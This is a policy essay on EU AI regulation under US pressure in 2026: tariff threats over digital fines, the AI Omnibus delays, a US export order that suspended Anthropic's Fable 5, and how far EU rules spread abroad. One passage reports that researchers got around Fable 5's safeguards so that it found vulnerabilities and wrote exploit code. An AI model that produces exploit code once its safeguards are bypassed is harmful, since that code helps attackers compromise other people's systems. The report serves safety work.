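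By spring 2026, the pressure had led the Commission to listen to Washington. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". Euronews (2026) reported, also in April, that the EU had begun to stress areas of cooperation instead of fines.

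The Commission nevertheless fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026 for breaking the DMA. Of that, €460 million was for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and €430 million was for preventing app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its Play Store. The total is about a quarter of 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet.

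Trump replied the next day that the EU would "pay a very big price" and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". According to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*, he promised to "immediately initiate" an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds discriminatory. Mason noted in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive a dormant one from his first term into digital taxes.

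Four months later the investigation had not begun. On 28 November the conservative site Townhall was still urging Trump to open it, in *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026). His administration gave other official reasons for the tariffs it did introduce or propose. In July it put duties of at least 10% on goods from about 60 trading partners, citing forced labour. On 25 November Greer's office proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, or 20% if it finds the EU's commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The lower rate matches the Turnberry cap. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU expected Washington to respect the cap.

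The gap between those two rates shows roughly how much pressure tariffs can exert. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, according to Eurostat. Five extra percentage points would add about €26 billion a year in tariffs, before exemptions and lost sales, and American importers would bear part of it. By comparison, the largest AI Act fine that the Commission could impose on Anthropic in 2027 is about $1.5 billion. A dispute about a chatbot could therefore hurt companies outside the AI industry, such as a carmaker in Stuttgart, which would complain to its government.

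### Has the Commission held back?

The Financial Times reported that Trump's threats had influenced how the Commission treated American companies over the previous 18 months and had divided its staff over how firmly to apply the new rules. Speaking about technology, an unnamed European official told the newspaper, "We are not stupid. We avoid unnecessary provocations." Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* carries the account in Romanian. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops it from opening cases.

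The size of the fines seems to support the unnamed official. The DMA fines so far, on Apple, Meta and Google, total €1.6 billion, while a single antitrust fine on Google from 2018 came to €4.1 billion. Felix Styma, who coordinates a coalition of European digital firms, calls the new fines a cost of doing business. Alexandre de Streel of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, responds that the DMA is meant to change conduct and shouldn't be measured by its fines. Both spoke to Politico, whose report appears in Bulgarian in 24 Chasa's *Брюксел променя подхода си за регулиране на големите технологични компании* (2026).

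The Commission's increasing use of orders that carry no fine strengthens De Streel's point. In July one such order made Google share search data with competitors, and another made it open its Android phone software to rival AI assistants. Greer objected to both at least as strongly as to the fine. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he called them "a de facto forced technology transfer". If the Commission avoided fines to placate Washington, it failed, but Google still had to change its products.

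In their July complaints, Greer and Trump cited the DMA and earlier fines but did not mention the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that American lawmakers who had called for an investigation two days before the Google decision also named the DMA and the DSA. The Commission did not visibly slow down on AI afterwards. It sent its first requests for information a month after Trump's threat and put ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter duties a week after that. But a request for information puts little burden on an American company, so a decision on a fine or a withdrawal will be a better test of whether US pressure affects the Commission.

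Threats work better against EU decisions that need unanimous agreement. A new EU-wide tax needs the approval of all 27 member states, so a foreign government can block it by scaring just one of them into refusing. In June, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. European leaders were still discussing a European tax on Big Tech in November, with Ireland, Malta, Sweden and the Netherlands reluctant, as Business AM's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports. The Commission can impose an AI Act fine without a unanimous vote, so a single government cannot block it.

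The Commission is vulnerable, though, because it both negotiates trade for the whole EU and enforces the AI Act. Washington can offer it lower tariffs in return for lenient enforcement. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) suggests taking digital enforcement out of the Commission, chiefly to make enforcement more accurate and independent. A separate regulator would also have no role in tariff negotiations.

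Delay may help the Europeans. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described the Commission's approach last summer as buying time through dialogue, according to insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς* (2026). American courts had already struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and his party then lost the midterm elections. In Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*, an EU diplomat asked of the Americans, "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" Constant threats can lose their effect, because a government that expects tariffs whatever it does gains little from giving way.

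### What the AI Omnibus changed

The clearest retreat in EU AI law is the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, shortly before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
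| Duties for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | From August 2025 | Same |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | From August 2026 | Same |
| Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | Same |
| Maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Same |
| Supervision of chatbots and other systems whose maker also built the model | Shared between the AI Office and national authorities | Chiefly the AI Office |

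The Omnibus gave frontier developers no relief from the duties on models, and it strengthened the office that supervises them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that American threats dictated the changes, since the leading developers are American. The postponement helped companies that make or buy high-risk systems, including European banks, employers and manufacturers of medical devices and machinery.

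In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The Commission also had a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules, because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that their systems comply.

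Worry about Europe's economy made officials receptive. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. By 2025 the Commission had made simplifying rules a general policy that went well beyond AI.

American pressure probably mattered less, but there was some. When Greer complained in December 2025, European officials replied that they were only applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease upcoming ones, according to Semafor. They could present the delay as a sign of goodwill, whatever had caused it. The survival of the frontier rules is also weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. Those duties were already in force and most of the leading American developers had signed the Code of Practice, so removing them would have been harder than postponing rules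 that had not yet taken effect.

Bruegel describes a less direct American influence, arguing that the EU wants its own frontier developers so badly that it is adopting the American approach and discarding its own principles. On that view, American success shaped European policy and would have done so even without tariff threats.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Their report reached the government.

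On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Harvard Law Review explains that this was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models and on access to them unprecedented.

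Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law.

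Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he had given no details. It later reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran that test in its own defence, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

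Some people suspected another motive for the order. In February, Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its models as dangerous. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

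Lutnick's motive matters for Europe. If he wanted to punish or restrain Anthropic, Europeans were not the target and the episode may not recur in that form. If he wanted to keep the strongest models away from foreigners, it could happen with every new model.

#### How access returned

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on 14 June, calling the security risks "a shared challenge" and saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission could do little else under EU law, because the AI Act does not oblige any developer to sell in Europe.

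The decisive negotiations were between Anthropic and the US government. The company's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June, and Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France that week. The Commission also held talks with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain received no special treatment even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

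On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote that the company had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went first to American organisations while Anthropic was still discussing access for its partners abroad, and ENISA did not begin testing it until September.

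The return had conditions, though Anthropic presents them as its own commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised selected government bodies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing capacity and staff for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

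A programmer in Lisbon who uses Fable 5 therefore works with a filter that Anthropic built with the US government, and no EU institution had a say in it. Lutnick changed a frontier product worldwide in 18 days, without a statute on AI. Bradford's last condition partly explains this. Anthropic could not separate its American customers from the rest, so a rule about foreigners affected all of them.

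The method was crude, and the companies want something more predictable. When the White House asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, OpenAI complied but wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Both developers were asking the administration to write down how it reviews new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A fixed American procedure would make sudden cut-offs less likely, but Washington would also routinely be the first to examine every frontier model.

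#### Could Washington keep EU inspectors out?

The June order did not conflict with the AI Act, but a similar one could. The order covered any foreign national, so an AI Office official who wanted to test Fable 5 would have needed a US licence. The Commission has since gained the power to demand access, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer that had to choose between paying that fine and breaking US export law, which carries criminal penalties, would almost certainly follow US law.

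US restrictions hardly weaken EU rules for a model that no European can use, because the Commission has nobody to protect from it. The damage would come if the US government let companies sell a model in Europe but forbade them to show foreign officials the version without its usual filters. The Commission could then restrict the model for lack of evidence, but that would deprive Europeans of it. The US government has not imposed such a ban, and the legal basis for one would be open to challenge. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a developer that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything.

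### Can Europe threaten to exclude what it needs?

The Commission's threat to take a model off the market becomes less believable the more Europeans rely on that model. If European hospitals, banks and ministries depended on a few American models, a developer could refuse a demand and wait for the Commission to back down. The US government could also threaten to cut off supply if the Commission enforced the Act too strictly.

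Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that European leaders confuse "rule-making capacity with future-shaping capacity". As support, they cite the Commission's own action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published on 7 July, in which the Commission warned that Europe could remain "a vulnerable user" of foreign systems that others "can suddenly switch off".

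#### Other models remained available

A week after the order, Afek Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, argued in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the harm from losing a model depends on how much better it is than the best substitute. He notes that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still on sale, that open-weight models were only months behind, and that most work does not need the best model. He adds that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. He makes an exception for cyber defence, where being months behind can mean that attackers find a weakness before defenders do.

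June was a mild test, however. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and users lost access for less than three weeks. It would be much more disruptive for a bank to lose a model it had used for two years.

Substitute models also help the Commission pressure developers more than they help Europe withstand US restrictions. If the Commission excluded one developer's model, customers could switch to another American one, so the threat of exclusion is believable as long as the rivals comply. A US order restricting all frontier developers would leave Europeans with Mistral and the open-weight models, most of them Chinese. After Shamir wrote, the United States came closer to such an order when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

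#### Developers need European customers

The EU market is worth too much for American developers to leave willingly, but Europeans still lost access to Anthropic's two best models in June. Anthropic stopped selling them everywhere within hours because the US government told it to.

The revenue developers earn in Europe could still influence US policy indirectly, if they lobbied Washington to keep the market open. Shamir wants Europe to strengthen that incentive by hosting the data centres that developers lack. Demand is high enough that Anthropic agreed in May to pay xAI, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Shamir compares Europe to China, a market so valuable that the US government let Nvidia sell chips there. A reader's comment under his article points out that China's importance only delayed US controls on chip exports, and that an American company must obey an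 American order wherever its servers are.

Shamir also expected the order to be short-lived because it locked out the foreign researchers American developers rely on. That was a sound reason in June, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before he lifted the wider controls. A future order could exempt foreign employees from the start and keep foreign customers out for as long as the government wanted.

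#### Chip-making equipment

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Without them, manufacturers could not produce the next generations of AI hardware. Shamir lists this as one way American developers depend on allies, along with their reliance on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and suppliers in Japan.

Wim Casteels, a researcher in Antwerp, replies that ASML's monopoly does not give Europe strategic control, because Europe cannot build a chokepoint on someone else's supply chain (summarised in Hendrix, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*). The way the machines are made and licensed supports his argument. ASML makes their light source in San Diego, which gives the US government a say over their export, and the Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences. An embargo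 would also work slowly, since it would delay new factories but leave chips already in data centres running, and it would hurt Taiwan before it hurt California.

Equipment is therefore a deterrent against a lasting American embargo, but of little use against an 18-day cut-off. The same applies to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU respond to economic pressure by restricting a foreign country's trade, services and access to public contracts. The EU could use it against American technology companies, but while the EU has few substitutes for their services, this would restrict services its own businesses need.

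The argument from dependence is too strong for 2026, because the Commission could remove one frontier model today without serious harm to the European economy. The argument would become more accurate each year that European organisations built their work around the same two or three suppliers.

### Competing remedies

The day before the export order, a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of the coming years. They want Europe to compete at the frontier and warn that it otherwise faces economic and political irrelevance. Their scenario placed an American restriction on access in 2029, but the real one came the day after publication. In the scenario, Europe depends on American AI, the United States does not depend on Europe in the same way, and "obvious retaliation is self-defeating", as quoted by Sevenard and Cook.

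A European frontier developer would give the Commission an alternative when it threatened an American one, but building one would be expensive. In its July action plan, the Commission put the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, only part of it from public money. Shamir observes that Meta will spend $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that Europe depends on the United States for more than models, which would leave a European developer relying on American chips and cloud services.

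Bradford now thinks that regulation alone is not enough. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Bradford (2026) proposes selective sovereignty, rejecting both the illusion of complete technological independence and resignation to being a vassal. Being selective means deciding which dependencies Europe can live with. For enforcement, the first to remove would be those that let a foreign government disable essential services or the regulator itself. For example, a hospital can use an American chatbot to draft letters, but the AI Office would be unwise to run its safety tests on servers that the US government could order shut down.

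Bruegel doubts that Europe needs its own company at the frontier of AI. In a February 2026 article, four months before the export order, it argued that the rules a developer follows matter more than where it comes from, since a European company can also break European rules. It also said that leadership rarely lasts, because competitors can train their models on a leader's outputs, and that Europe would gain more from using AI in its industries. Bruegel favours enforcing the AI Act firmly and supporting open-source models.

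The June order weakens the first of those claims, because Europeans' access to Fable 5 depended on its developer's nationality, regardless of the model's compliance with EU rules. The article partly addresses this by also recommending enough computing and cloud capacity to keep the economy running through a disruption. Open-weight models are a few months behind the leading models, so running them on that capacity would be a cheap backup for ordinary work, but it would not be adequate for cyber defence. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so relying on them would replace one foreign supplier with another, although nobody can switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded.

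The Commission has committed to parts of several remedies. Its July plan calls for "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" and a European Blueprint on access to advanced models, with fallback measures in case a developer or foreign government withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook welcome the blueprint, but only as a supplement to European models. The blueprint is the part the Commission can finish soonest, and it could start by finding out which essential services would stop working if a particular American model suddenly became unavailable.

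## Do EU values win followers for EU rules?

The EU presents its AI law as an expression of its values and hopes governments with similar values will follow. In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford expected democracies to come to prefer Europe's rights-driven model of digital regulation to America's market-driven one, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Several governments have since written rules for advanced AI, but these overlap with the EU's mostly on safety. The emphasis on rights, which Bradford considered Europe's advantage, has spread much less.

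### Where the values appear in the frontier rules

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, has the same legal force as the EU treaties and covers privacy, free expression, equal treatment and a fair trial, among other things. Under Article 1, the AI Act is meant to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety and the rights in the Charter, including democracy and the rule of law.

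The Charter affects frontier models mainly through two definitions. Systemic risks include threats to fundamental rights, and serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect those rights. If a model exposed thousands of private conversations, for example, its developer might have to report the incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

The Code of Practice gives rights less weight. Of the four risks that developers must always assess, only harmful manipulation is mainly about rights and democracy. Discrimination is not on the list, although developers must add any other systemic risk they find. The Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, but not frontier developers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how an AI system could harm the people it affects. This duty starts only in December 2027, and according to Uuk, the Commission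 is still collecting comments on a draft template.

The duties are precautionary because developers must look for dangers before anyone has been harmed. The precaution is mild, since developers can release a model without the Commission's approval. Democratic control comes from the elected politicians who passed the Act, though independent experts wrote the detailed methods in the Code.

### Justifying rules and exporting them

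Values can justify the rules to Europeans, who bear some of the burden when a feature arrives late or a chatbot refuses more requests. They can vote for a different Parliament, and courts can annul a decision that violates the Charter. The Charter also guarantees developers a fair hearing and the freedom to conduct a business. Lutnick's export order in June, a letter from one official, had much less democratic and legal backing. In December von der Leyen again called for clear rules and for keeping humans in control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). Europeans can accept that reasoning even if no other government does.

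Persuading foreign governments is harder. A government can share the EU's values and still think a different law protects those values better. It can also copy the EU's law for reasons unrelated to values.

Governments have copied the GDPR partly for practical reasons. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, so a government that adopts similar rules helps its own companies. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes part of the GDPR's influence to this incentive and cites Brazil's data protection law and California's Consumer Privacy Act as laws it inspired. The AI Act offers no comparable reward for copying its rules on frontier models. Bradford has suggested that buyers may prefer AI that meets high standards because they trust it more. If so, governments would gain a reason to adopt strict rules, but it would again be mainly economic.

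### What other governments require

The table compares eight sets of rules with the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

| Law or bill | What it asks of frontier developers | Main overlap with the EU | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI framework act, in force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing | A computing threshold, extra rules for sensitive uses, a local representative for foreign companies | Maximum fine of about $20,000 |
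| Japan: AI promotion act, 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | Very little | No fines |
| Brazil: bill 2338 | Extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk categories and the idea of systemic risk | Not yet law in May 2026 |
| Vietnam: AI law, passed December 2025 | Mostly duties that depend on how a system is used | Risk levels and conformity checks | Little aimed at frontier models as such |
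| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Covers catastrophic risk, not fundamental rights |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California, but report incidents within 72 hours | As for California | As for California |
| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside checks on developers | Audits are compulsory every year |
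| US Congress: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Undergo evaluations, with a regulator able to block dangerous models | Evaluation and the power to keep a model off the market | MONITOR would require approval before release |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the EU, Korean and Californian rules and concludes that it is too early to tell how any of them will affect risk. On paper, they already differ a lot in severity. A Korean fine of $20,000 would not matter to OpenAI, but the AI Act's maximum fine would. The EU is not the strictest on every point, though. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than some of the Code's, and the Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in cases where Illinois will require it.

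A broader comparison also finds that jurisdictions address similar subjects with unequal legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use and regulate the models. The paper counts the EU among them. It looks for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a model developer to have its models evaluated.

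This seems to be evidence against the idea that other governments are following the EU, but values may not be the reason. Schwab and colleagues point out that these governments face companies that they can neither license nor tax. A government with a small market may agree with all of Article 55 and still doubt that OpenAI would obey a national version of it. But a small market does not always stop a government from trying, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers.

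### Similar laws and borrowed laws

Two laws can be similar without one being copied from the other, and lawmakers rarely name a foreign model in a statute. The best evidence of copying is the drafters' own accounts and shared details that two legislatures would be unlikely to choose independently.

Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, so a government that uses the term has probably read the EU's text or something based on it. But three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define the term. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, which have the least effect on developers.

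Of the countries in the table, Brazil shows the strongest evidence of borrowing from the EU. The commission of jurists that prepared its bill studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and the bill uses similar risk categories and the idea of systemic risk. Brazil had already drawn on the GDPR for its privacy law, so its lawyers knew the European approach. The bill was still a proposal when *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) appeared in May, so the result is uncertain.

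The evidence that Korea followed the EU is mixed. Its rules for "high-impact" uses resemble the EU's high-risk rules, and both laws require foreign companies to have a local representative. But Korean legislators were working on AI bills before the EU finished its own, and Korea already required foreign online services to appoint one. Vietnam's risk levels and conformity checks also resemble the EU's, although conformity checks are common in product regulation around the world.

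Japan had access to the European text and chose a much lighter law, hoping to attract AI companies. The EU still influenced Japan, but did not win it as a follower. Sabel and Zeitlin's theory, in which governments learn from one another's experiments, fits this case better than Bradford's does.

American states have borrowed from each other. New York's act has "nearly identical text" to California's, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Neither act closely copies the EU's rules. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on an earlier comparison, report that California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. California measures catastrophe in deaths and dollars, so a model that violated the privacy of millions would fall outside its definition. The overlap between the American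 and EU rules on safety frameworks probably comes from the developers' own earlier policies.

#### The bills before Congress

The three main federal proposals resemble EU law more closely in the powers they would create. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The EU's AI Office already has versions of both powers. But the bills have plausible American sources. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release, would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI draft, which would place government evaluators inside companies, came a few weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting private ones.

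Kyler's *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden some state laws. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. A draft bill that Anthropic has sent to members of Congress would override some of those laws. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft takes language from California's laws and lets a judge halt a model only if it poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bradford's theory predicts this kind of lobbying, but here the strict rule came from California rather than the EU.

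Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, may borrow a number from the EU. It would pause the development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the definition as 10²⁵ "integer or floating-point operations". California's law and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI use the same phrase, with a threshold ten times as high. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The sponsors may have taken the number from Europe and the wording from American law, or they may have lowered the American threshold. Either way, they used it for a ban that the EU has never proposed.

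None of this rules out European influence. American sponsors have good reason not to credit Brussels, because many of their colleagues dislike its digital laws. The administration has also adopted at least one similar demand. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But the administration threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, so the summer's incidents are a more likely cause of this demand than admiration for the Code.

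The bills may not pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier safety rules in both parties but predicts that divided government will affect what passes and when. If the MONITOR Act became law, the United States would regulate model releases more strictly than the EU does. Under Bradford's theory, developers would then design their models for approval by an American regulator, and Europeans would get the same models.

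### The form of the law without its values

Almada and Radu think the EU should worry about succeeding in spreading its rules as well as about failing. Writing while legislators were finishing the AI Act, they point out that it uses methods from product-safety law because it rests mostly on the EU's power over the single market.

Product-safety law treats a risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. This works well for a heater that might catch fire, but badly for a monitoring system that makes a million people slightly more careful about what they write, because no individual suffers a severe injury. Developers must also turn broad legal requirements into software, and private standards bodies settle technical questions in discussions that few citizens can follow. Almada and Radu conclude that the AI Act can miss important harms to rights even when everyone complies.

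If companies apply EU standards worldwide, customers may assume that a compliant product respects their rights, and engineers may neglect whatever the standards leave out. Governments outside the EU could copy these gaps into law. The EU's treaty limits do not apply to them, so most are free to protect rights directly, but some lack the expertise to write their own rules and may adopt the European text. The EU's legal approach would then spread, but with weaker protection for the values the EU wanted to promote.

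Almada and Radu find an example in the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The treaty could have covered what the Act missed, but the EU's governments told the Commission to keep it consistent with the Act, and the Commission pressed for the EU's risk-based approach. The treaty has not attracted a worldwide following either. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

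Part of the argument's forecast has not come true so far, because few countries have copied the Act closely. The argument also applies less to frontier models than to hiring software. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers life, and product-safety law can handle that kind of danger, at least in principle. Election manipulation is a better example of what worries Almada and Radu.

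Vietnam illustrates how a country can adopt the form of the EU's AI rules without the values behind them. A one-party state can sort AI systems by risk and require conformity checks without holding competitive elections or allowing courts to overrule the government. In Europe, the Charter, the GDPR and independent judges make up for some of what the AI Act leaves out, but a country that copied only the Act would not have these safeguards.

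### A countermodel with the middle powers

Some Europeans now think more about finding partners than winning followers. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), recommends a "credible countermodel" to the United States and China, built with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. According to the study, governments can influence AI by controlling companies directly through regulation or by changing how much power companies have, mainly through competition law. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's goals, and the study argues that the Trump administration is moving in that direction.

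The EU regulates firmly, but a few companies hold much of the power in its AI market. CERRE argues that Europe and its partners need AI more for their economies than for geopolitical power, so it recommends that the EU combine moderate state control with more competition. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, would benefit from lighter regulation but not from tougher competition enforcement, so the recommendations only partly match their interests.

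The EU would have to change too under this plan. CERRE finds that the middle powers prefer voluntary rules and international harmonisation, so a common model would probably be softer than the AI Act. Canada, for example, has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. It is still among the EU's closest partners on AI. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, attended von der Leyen's September speech, in which she proposed turning the EU's trade agreement with Canada into a wider alliance that would cover AI, Help Net Security reports. She also promised to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models and on early warnings.

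*Regulate or stagnate* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes extending cooperation to Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, noting that all of them signed the statement of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Their signatures are weak evidence of common values. China also signed, the United States and Britain did not, and according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the statement shares many of the AI Act's concerns but does not refer to the Act.

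Cooperating on safety tests requires less agreement than sharing a model of society. Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI Office can compare test results on cyberattacks even if Britain and the EU disagree about privacy law. This may be why von der Leyen's practical offers to partners were about evaluation and security.

### The push for a global agreement

In September 2026, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, called for UN members to explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The countries cited risks to safety and security and cases in which AI systems had broken into real computers. On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026,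 *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Canada has a more specific proposal, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. If developers had to wait for the result, that would go beyond what the AI Act requires. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support the board.

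The most concrete text so far is the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results, and evaluation by independent outsiders.

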